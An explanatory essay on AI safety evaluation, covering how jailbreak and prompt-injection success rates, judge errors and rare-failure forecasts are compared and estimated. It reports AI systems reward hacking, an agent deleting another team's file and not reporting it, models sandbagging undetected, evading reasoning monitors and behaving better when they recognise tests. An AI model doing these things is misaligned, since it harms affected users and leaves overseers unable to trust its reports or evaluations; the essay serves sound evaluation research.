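If one model were safest on every harm, it would come first whatever the weights. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is a good place to check whether any model is, because it reports its 17 benchmarks separately. It sorts them into nine risk areas. Four are catastrophic (chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five are general (security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias). The general areas are nearly identical to those in the taxonomy Artificial Analysis published with its index, a project in which Gray Swan is a partner. The two organizations mostly agree about which harms exist, but only Artificial Analysis combines the results into one score.

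The weapons benchmarks measure the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. The reward hacking benchmark has no attacker and measures how often an agent working on an ordinary task either satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly or does something it shouldn't in order to finish. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

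| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These three models are in the same order in all three columns, so any set of weights would rank them Astra, Sol, Neon. But two of the columns measure closely related harms, and two of the models are related models from the same company.

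The agreement does not hold for indirect prompt injection, in which agents are attacked indirectly. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on this measure, even though Gemini 4 models did much worse than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on the reward hacking test, cheating in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. A company whose agents read email from strangers could therefore reasonably pick a different model from a company whose agents edit its own code, even if both used the same results.

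The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents cheating as a wider warning sign. Faisal cites some support for this from research that Anthropic published in August, which found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. The finding is a reason to give reward hacking more weight as a sign of other loss-of-control problems, but it gives little support for using reward hacking as a proxy for prompt injection, where the models rank in a different order.

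Some of the reward hacking ranks are also uncertain. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An interval that wide is about what 140 independent runs would give. It is narrow enough to separate Claude Opus 5.5 from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, but its upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%.

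Averaging the Tracker's scores would create further problems. The benchmarks cover different sets of models, 54 for each weapons test and 20 for reward hacking, so many models would be missing scores. The scales also differ, so developers would gain most by working on whichever test had the largest numbers. Halving a model's cheating rate from 62.8% to 31.4% would improve an equal average of the three columns above by more than 10 points, while eliminating a 6.2% failure rate on biological weapons would improve it by about 2.

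### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The tests must estimate the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure it accurately (measurement validity). In their drug trial analogy, nobody would compare the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on an old one, however many patients took part.

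Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red teamers often make this mistake. The study that allowed 392 tries per request reported 89% success against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an older attack that got only one try. They suggest giving the older method 392 of the attack strings it produces along the way, which would at least give both methods the same number of tries.

To meet the first condition, an evaluator has to define what counts as success, which harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker knows and can do. Changing any of these changes the quantity being measured, even if its name stays the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* notes that HELM's version of the HarmBench benchmark sends each request directly and uses its own classifier as judge, whereas the original wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a different judge. The 99.5% that *Jailbreak-Zero*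 reported for GPT-4o on HarmBench came from a third procedure, which allowed up to 30 tries per request. A reader who found results from all three under the name "HarmBench" could easily mistake differences in procedure for differences in safety.

The Safety Index also tests models under two sets of conditions, but does so deliberately. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters on it, and runs open models on its own machines without safety classifiers. It reasons that a motivated attacker can download an open model and remove the filters. The comparison is fair for judging what such an attacker could get, but misleading for a bank choosing between a closed model and an open one that it would run behind a filter, because the open model's score leaves the filter out.

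### From one attempt to a hundred

Even 100 tries can matter more than any difference between models. At a 1% success rate per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The same model may therefore score 1% on one test and 63% on another. Faisal reports 94.3% over 15 attempts for indirect prompt injection against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This is probably the chance of at least one success, in which case a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce it. Comparing the 94.3% directly with the one-attempt scores for weapons would greatly exaggerate the difference.

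Converting between the two is unreliable, though, because real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of harmful requests always work and the other 99% never do. The success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a hundred. An average of 1% per attempt is compatible with any hundred-attempt rate between this one and the rate for independent attempts.

Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, published data on 3 December that show how large this effect can be. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to agents built on 15 open-weight models. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet connection and got five tries at every request. On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. If every request had a 15% chance of working on each try, 56% of the requests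 would have worked at least once in five tries, but only 28.8% did.

The failures must therefore cluster on certain requests, certain models or both. The results would roughly fit if agents complied half the time with 30% of the requests and never with the rest, which would give 15% on one try and 29% over five. Further tries would then add almost nothing. Knowing that failures cluster is more useful to a developer than either percentage, because it suggests fixing how agents respond to particular kinds of request.

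Arena's results also differ by harm, with compliance in 18.9% of runs for fraud and 11.6% for cyberattacks. They also show that it can be hard to decide what counts as a refusal. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases the model used a tool once before finally refusing. A judge that read only the final message would record these cases as full refusals, although the agent might already have done some of the damage.

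### Eight judges, one set of replies

Wan and colleagues also tested seven other automatic judges on the 1,040 hand-labelled replies they used for Llama Guard 3. The replies came from one attack method, tried on 520 harmful requests against two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Apparently safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | No clear difference |
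| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama 3 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama 2 |

The two automatic judges reversed the ranking for unrelated reasons. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 real breaks on Llama 3, and 14 of those were fake news or other misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool, which has no misinformation category, flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the human had not counted. Nearly all of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons, and the tool appears to have flagged them because of their subject. A paper that used only one of these judges could have reported a difference between the models that the human labels don't support. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap was statistically significant with OpenAI's tool but not with HarmBench's classifier.

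Judges can also disagree without either being wrong. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Some judges flagged it for violence and others treated it as a parody. Wan and colleagues separate two questions that judges tend to mix, whether the model did as it was told and whether the result could hurt anyone. In their own labeling, they weighed these questions differently depending on the harm. For weapons or hacking, they counted a reply with steps as a break even if the steps wouldn't work, but they counted fake news only if it was plausible enough to do harm.

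That is a sensible standard for each harm separately, but it means that a 5% failure rate for weapons and a 5% rate for misinformation measure different things, and averaging them hides the difference. Most papers don't address the issue. Of the 76 that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

The problem is worst when attacks rarely succeed. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but 39 of the 48 replies in which the attack really succeeded were among the 112 on which they disagreed. Every judge ranked a much stronger attack, which alters the model itself, far above the first. Judge quality therefore matters more for comparing two models that both resist well, as a safety index must at the top of its table, than for showing that one attack is very effective.

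### False alarms when the true rate is 0.1%

Suppose a judge misses 10% of real breaks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and a model gives harmful help on 0.1% of attempts. By Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, the expected result is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 99.9% = 2.1%.

In 100,000 attempts there would be 100 real breaks. The judge would catch 90 of them and add 1,998 false alarms, so the reported rate would be 2.1%, about 21 times the true one. If a second model failed twice as often, at 0.2%, its reported rate would be 2.2%, and few readers would notice the difference.

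An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of breaks caught − false-alarm rate).

Here that gives (2.088% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. But the evaluator has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. An estimate of 1.9% instead of 2% would double the answer to 0.21%, and an estimate of 2.1% would make it negative. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 75,000 harmless replies labelled by people. A more realistic sample of 200 leaves a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

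The correction works well for common failures. If the true rate were 5%, the same error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would shift the corrected estimate only to 5.1%. For rare, serious harms, people should read the flagged replies instead. In the example, they would read 2,088 of the 100,000 replies, which would take one person a few weeks at most, and would find the 90 real breaks. The 10 that the judge missed would remain among the almost 98,000 unflagged replies.

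A judge can distort comparisons even when it is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured failure rate is 60%. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. Researchers found a similar problem when testing Claude 2.1. Two of their judges often mistook one of its safe ways of replying for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

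### How evaluators respond

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging sometimes make fair comparison impossible. Evaluators have adopted several partial remedies. For its FORTRESS leaderboard, Scale Labs writes separate marking criteria for each prompt and uses a panel of AI judges. It also scores risk and needless refusals separately, so readers can decide how much usefulness they would give up for safety.

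Breaking results down by attack also helps. *Proprietary Problems*, a report on 15 models by Cisco, which sells AI security products, recommends publishing success rates for each family of attacks with every new model. It also recommends that a person investigate when a model's rates under two test regimes differ by more than 15 percentage points. If evaluators applied that threshold to harms, it would flag Model A's 30% category but miss a jump from 0.1% to 5% on biological weapons, which would be far more alarming.

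To handle judge error, Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harm, checking the judge against a small set of human labels, and reporting results under more than one judge. Chouldechova and colleagues would add error rates for each model and each attack method. Doing this for a combined index would take a lot of human labeling. The Safety Index leaderboard has 56 models, so checking 200 replies per model on each of five tests would mean reading 56,000 replies. An evaluator could reduce that number by checking only the models whose ranks are close.

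Separate reporting also lets readers weight the harms themselves. Faisal notes that Gray Swan releases its scores for each model and environment for free, so a hospital or a bank could combine them according to the harms it worries about most. The company pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from running the same items with a different judge to see whether the ranking holds.

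## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on a model's plausible failure rate, but it doesn't show that the model never fails. Language models answer billions of requests a day, so a failure rate too low to show up in a test can still produce many failures in real use.

### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

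(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all of n independent tests, the *rule of three* gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 0.03%. But if the evaluator split those tests equally among fourteen harm categories, each category had only about 714 tests, and its own upper limit is 0.42%. The two limits are consistent because the overall rate would still be 0.03% if one category failed 0.42% of the time and the other thirteen never failed.

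Each limit also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with fourteen of them the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 51%. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of categories, and Painsky (2022) applies it to the rule of three in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. The 3 in the formula becomes −ln(0.05/14), or about 5.6, and the limit rises to 0.79%.

| Claim after 10,000 clean tests | Upper limit | Failures per million requests at that limit |
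|---|---|---|
| All categories pooled | 0.03% | 300 |
| One category out of 14 | 0.42% | 4,200 |
| All 14 limits hold together | 0.79% | 7,900 |

The correction is necessary if the evaluator would have published a limit for whichever categories showed no failures. An evaluator who had committed to make a joint claim only if all fourteen showed none could use 0.42% for every category, because any category with a higher failure rate would have produced a failure in testing at least 95% of the time.

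These limits are the highest failure rates consistent with the test results, not estimates of the true rates, which may be far lower. Showing that one category fails at most once in a million replies would take 3 million tests without a failure, and doing so for fourteen categories would take 42 million. Almost any judge would wrongly flag some of that many replies as failures.

Painsky also derives a limit that doesn't depend on the number of kinds of failure, for samples in which every request could reveal any kind. With 10,000 requests, any one kind that didn't appear has a probability of at most about 0.1%. For fourteen kinds, the standard correction gives a tighter limit of 0.056%. Painsky's limit is better only when there are more than about 1,000 kinds, or when nobody knows how many there are.

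### Using near misses

The rule of three treats all clean results alike, even though one query that passed the test might draw a harmful reply once in fifty tries and another might never do so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that the test didn't produce. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. The forecast takes five steps:

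1. Draw a set of test queries from the same source as the queries expected in real use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises, and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line through those ten points: ln(share of queries that score higher) = a × score + b.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back into a probability.

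The last step gives the elicitation probability of the worst query likely to appear in a deployment of that size. With 1,000 test queries, the ten highest scores run from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, and the line extends that trend to rarer queries.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the elicitation probability by a constant factor. The invented example below uses a factor of one half.

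| Worst query among | Elicitation probability | Base-10 logarithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | −8 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | −4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | −2 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | −1 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 queries would include one that causes a failure in 10% of attempts.

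The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of those values tends towards one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is approximately straight far enough out in the tail.

The same line yields two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one harmful reply if the model answers every query once:

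1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even if each query is very unlikely to draw one. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of drawing a harmful reply, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these queries and checked the forecasts against much larger samples.

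Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword within it, rather than judging whole replies. The researchers could calculate this probability without generating any replies, which made a large experiment practical. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, so these probabilities are only a stand-in for the real risk.

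The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Test queries | Error of tail method | Error of log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
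| Share of queries above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| At least one harmful reply in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means the forecasts of the worst query were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. But 72% of them were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error. Results were better in one favourable setting, with 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, where 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten.

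The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The tail method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, while the baseline did so 72% of the time. The baseline's error for the share of dangerous queries grew as the test got larger, from 3.31 to 4.04. A bell curve fitted to every query mostly describes the ordinary ones, and more data about those doesn't correct its shape at the extreme.

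A smaller experiment came closer to real red teaming. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each query 100 times, or 500 times for some substances, and the researchers counted the replies that contained a keyword from the instructions. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would work more than half the time. However, a reply can contain a keyword without giving usable instructions.

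Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and had the model answer multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 different prompts. Forecasts of how many prompts would lead the model to pick the misaligned answer had an average error of 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. A model's answers to such questions may be weak evidence of what it does as an agent with real tools.

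The forecasts can also guide spending. In one experiment, a red team wanted the single most effective attack query and could buy either many queries from a cheap model or a tenth to a hundredth as many from a better one. Forecasts from small samples identified the right attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The gain is modest and concentrated in cases where a wrong choice would matter a lot.

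### Estimating each probability with fewer replies

The expensive step is estimating the elicitation probabilities. If a harmful reply appears once in 10,000 tries, 500 replies to the query will contain none 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published in April 2026, addresses this with the deliberately unsafe model mentioned earlier. The technique is *importance sampling*, and its estimate for a query is

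the average, over the unsafe model's replies, of h × (target's probability of the reply / unsafe model's probability of the reply),

where h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose 50 of the unsafe model's 500 replies are harmful, and the target is a thousand times less likely than the unsafe model to write each of them. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

The unsafe model has to resemble the target, or a few replies with huge weights will dominate the average. The researchers build it by adding a "steering" vector to the target's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They can also blend its predictions with the target's, or let the target take over after the first few words. An automatic search picks the combination that should give the steadiest estimates. On harmful queries, estimates from 1,000 of the unsafe model's replies generally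 matched those from 10,000 of the target's own.

Repeating a request exposed many more failures, as it had for Chouldechova and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 plainly harmful requests when it gave only its most predictable reply, but it complied with 74% of them at least once across 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five models tested, the rate rose from 0.3% to 18%.

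Small changes in wording had even larger effects, so a precise estimate for one wording is little help in predicting the risk from others. The researchers had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. One request about spreading xenophobia had about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4, but one of its rewordings had a 19% chance.

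To forecast across wordings, the researchers pooled all 7,725 rewrites and split them at random, with 30% for testing and 70% standing in for deployment. If F(t) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most t, then

chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds t = 1 − F(t)ⁿ.

Forecasts from the test portion closely matched the results on the rest, but the check was easy for two reasons. The deployment portion was only 2.3 times as large as the test portion, while Jones and colleagues forecast for deployments up to 900 times as large. And because the split was random, nearly all of the 309 requests had rewordings in both portions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict how a model will respond to new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show whether it can do so for new requests.

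The method also needs access to the model's weights, which developers have but outside evaluators of closed models usually lack. The experiments covered only single messages to models that don't reason before answering, although the paper sketches extensions to reasoning models and longer conversations.

### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Ordinary measures of error work badly for comparing methods that estimate tiny probabilities. If the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of zero has a negligible squared error, even though it wrongly implies that the failure is impossible. Measures based on ratios or logarithms give an estimate of zero an infinite error, so they can't rank methods that sometimes return zero.

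Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Ignoring ε, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive the same penalty when α is 1.5, but the underestimate's penalty is almost five times as large when α is 2.

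Parulekar and Liu used the score to compare methods of estimating how often a small language model, given random text, would predict a particular next word. An earlier study had measured the true rates, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion samples. Two methods that searched for inputs producing the word often found none and returned zero. An older method based on the model's internal activations tended to overestimate the rates. Parulekar and Liu's own method also uses activations, but it splits the rare event into stages and multiplies the chances of getting from each stage to the next. Its estimates were closer to the true rates on average but varied more.

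The best method depended on α. With equal penalties, the new method scored better on two of the three models and tied on the third. With heavier penalties for underestimates, the older method scored better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator might reasonably prefer the older method for a catastrophic harm, despite its bias, but the new one could be better for a harm where false alarms would divert staff from better-established problems.

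These experiments were far simpler than red teaming. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the "failure" was a single predicted word, which is much easier to define than a harmful answer. But the experiments do show that an evaluator should decide how bad an underestimate would be before choosing an estimator.

### When real queries differ from test queries

Both the rule of three and the tail forecasts assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests of some unusual kind, which make up 0.01% of the test pool but 1% of real traffic. The overall failure rate is then 0.001% in the pool and 0.1% in use. A test of 10,000 queries from the pool would find no failures about 90% of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.03%, which is correct for the pool but only about a third of the failure rate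 in use.

Developers often choose test queries unlike ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safety benchmark built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and notes that the benchmark's error rates don't represent average use.

OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulating real tasks reduces the mismatch between testing and actual use, at least for users who work like OpenAI's staff. Even if all 54,000 tasks had been independent and free of failures, the rule of three would still have allowed a failure rate of up to about one in 18,000. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

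### When the tail changes shape

Even if test queries came from real traffic, the fitted line might not continue beyond the test, because the test could miss a separate group of queries. If one query in 50,000 is a jailbreak that always works, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing it. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. In a deployment of a million queries, the jailbreak would appear about 20 times.

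When Jones and colleagues plotted the results of repeated sampling, many of the tails were close to straight, but not all. Chance can also tilt a line fitted to only ten points. In the invented example above, the logarithm halved with each tenfold increase in queries. If the fitted factor had been 0.7 instead of 0.5, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1.1% rather than 10%.

The experiments extrapolated by up to about three powers of ten, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require generating billions of queries. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting further requires extending the line only slightly more. The extension is short on the plot, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six powers of ten, and nobody has tested the method over that range. In their red-teaming experiment, the forecasts were already slightly too high,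 and the error grew with the distance extrapolated.

### When attackers adapt

The forecasts treat each query as an independent draw, which is reasonable when many people send queries without knowing about one another's attempts. But a determined attacker who finds a query that works 10% of the time can keep sending it or reword it until a version works better. The query's rarity in ordinary traffic therefore gives little protection against such an attacker.

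OpenAI tests fixed and adaptive attacks separately. The fixed set contains prompts that attacking models wrote to break earlier OpenAI models. In the adaptive test, the attacker reads the replies and changes its approach over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, GPT-6 Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This criterion measures what a persistent attacker could achieve better than the average failure rate does, although it covers only attackers as capable as the ones in the test.

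On OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attacks were independent, an attacker would still have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attacks. The safeguards OpenAI adds around its models in production might stop such an attacker much earlier.

Instead of forecasting, evaluators could use an optimizing attacker to search directly for the worst query. Jones and colleagues point out that this search may find a failure so rare that no user would encounter it, or miss a common one by covering the wrong queries.

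### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave better when it can recognise a test. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the model can recognise those too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is recent evidence that the problem is growing. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card's overview reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Other developers have the same difficulty. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found a year earlier that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested.

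The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate if a model never fails on the tests it recognises. Only the others then provide information, and the limit becomes

3 / (number of tests × share the model doesn't recognise).

If 10,000 tests find no failures but the model recognises 90% of them as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If the 10,000 tests are split evenly across fourteen categories, the limit for each category rises from 0.42% to 4.2%. If the model recognises every test, a clean result sets no limit.

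The evaluator doesn't know that share. OpenAI looks for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring instead of only the task, in the model's written chain of thought. This method can count only the cases the model puts into words, and OpenAI notes that such reasoning may not stay readable there. The September card also found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform on tests, could do so undetected. In some tests in the November card, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. A monitor's count of recognised tests is therefore best treated as a minimum.

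Mowshowitz goes further and argues that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume future Astra models will always detect when they are being tested. This is a prediction, and detecting a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. But an evaluator who wants to claim a very low failure rate needs evidence that the model behaves the same way outside tests, and a test without failures can't provide that evidence.

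Extreme-value forecasts can also mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. If recognition makes every test query less likely to draw a harmful reply, all the scores fall together, and the ten highest may still form a straight line. The forecast would then accurately predict the model's behavior in a larger test, but could underestimate how often it gives harmful replies in deployment.

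A model's ability to recognize tests probably matters less for some harms than for others. A request for weapons instructions looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal, so a model's refusal of the tester is some evidence that it would also refuse the criminal. But a model might cheat on a task or try to escape monitoring only when it believes nobody is checking.

A partial remedy is to collect evidence during real use. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This avoids much of the mismatch between test and real queries, and the forecast improves as evidence accumulates. However, it exposes users to the model while the developer is still learning how dangerous the model is.

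### Why each harm needs its own tail

Jones and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of their 19 substances. Pooling the samples would have taken fewer resources, but the ten highest scores in a pooled sample come mostly from whichever harm is easiest to elicit. In a test that mixed insults with weapons, all ten might involve insults, so the forecast could be excellent for insults but contain no information about weapons.

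The less likely of two harms can also become the more likely one as the number of queries grows. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries moves the logarithm of the worst query's elicitation probability a fifth of the way toward zero for Harm A and half of the way for Harm B.

| Worst query among | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 1% |
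| 100,000 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 32% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, Harm A's worst query is 100 times as dangerous as Harm B's, but at a million queries, Harm B's worst is more than three times as dangerous as Harm A's. An evaluator who allocated the remaining budget using only the test results would direct it to Harm A, even though Harm B is more dangerous at the larger scale.

The number of messages sent in deployment also differs by harm. If users send ten million messages about health and 10,000 about explosives, the evaluator should extend the health forecast to ten million messages and the explosives forecast to 10,000. Extending both to the total traffic would exaggerate the risk from ordinary users asking about explosives, though a small group of persistent attackers could quickly raise the number of messages on that topic.

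Fitting a separate tail for each harm multiplies the number of replies needed. At 1,000 queries per harm and 100 replies per query, fourteen harms would take 1.4 million replies, and 100 replies can't measure an elicitation probability much below 1%. A developer with access to the weights could use importance sampling to reduce the number of replies by a factor of 10 to 20. An evaluator without that access could stop sampling the queries that look least dangerous, since only the ten highest scores for each harm enter the forecast.

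## Estimating the kinds of failure nobody has found

The method of Jones and colleagues can forecast rare failures only for harms that somebody has already named, because a tester has to write queries about the harm. To estimate how often a model explains how to make a particular chemical, for example, the tester writes queries about that chemical and extends the results to rarer queries.

A tester can still estimate how often such surprises will turn up, by counting the surprises so far.

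### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a red team has produced 500 breaks, and reviewers have sorted them into 60 kinds, such as "invents news of a disaster" or "reveals a home address". Some kinds turned up dozens of times, and 18 turned up exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next break is of a new kind is

kinds seen exactly once / all observations = 18/500 = 3.6%.

This chance is the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method for estimating it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers.

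The estimate can be justified by comparing each break with the other 499. For 18 of the 500 breaks, none of the others is of the same kind. If the breaks are independent draws from one fixed distribution, any of them could equally well have come last, so the last break had about an 18-in-500 chance of being a kind not seen before.

The 3.6% is a share of breaks, not of attempts. If the team needed 10,000 attempts to get its 500 breaks, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of failure is 18/10,000, or 0.18%.

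Nor does the missing mass give the number of kinds still to be found. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates that number from the number of new kinds that a given amount of further testing would reveal. For a small extension, the usual forecast of the latter is

r × (kinds seen once) − r² × (kinds seen twice) + r³ × (kinds seen three times) − …,

where r is the extra testing as a fraction of the testing so far. If 10 kinds appeared twice, another 50 breaks should add about 0.1 × 18 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.7 new kinds. The total number of kinds is much harder to estimate. A common formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, adds (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) to the number already seen. That gives 76 kinds here, but it would give 92 if only 5 kinds had appeared twice. Ecologists treat the result as a minimum.

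Even the 3.6% is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies this kind of estimate to facts in a model's training data and gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With 500 breaks, the guaranteed 95% margin is about 23 percentage points, so the missing mass could be as high as 26%, though this limit is very cautious. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, which for 500 breaks means a typical error of up to 3.5 points. With the 157,308 breaks from Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, the guaranteed margin would shrink to 1.3 points if the breaks were independent.

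Estimates from small samples are especially fragile because they depend on how many kinds were seen exactly once. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give the example of a language model that answered one question fifteen times. The answers had six meanings, three of which appeared once, so the estimate was 20%. One more or one fewer meaning seen once would have changed it by almost 7 percentage points. Their correction moves such estimates towards 50%, which represents not knowing. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* reports a search for better formulas to replace the estimate. The formulas it found reduced the squared error in over 93% of runs with at least as many samples as kinds.

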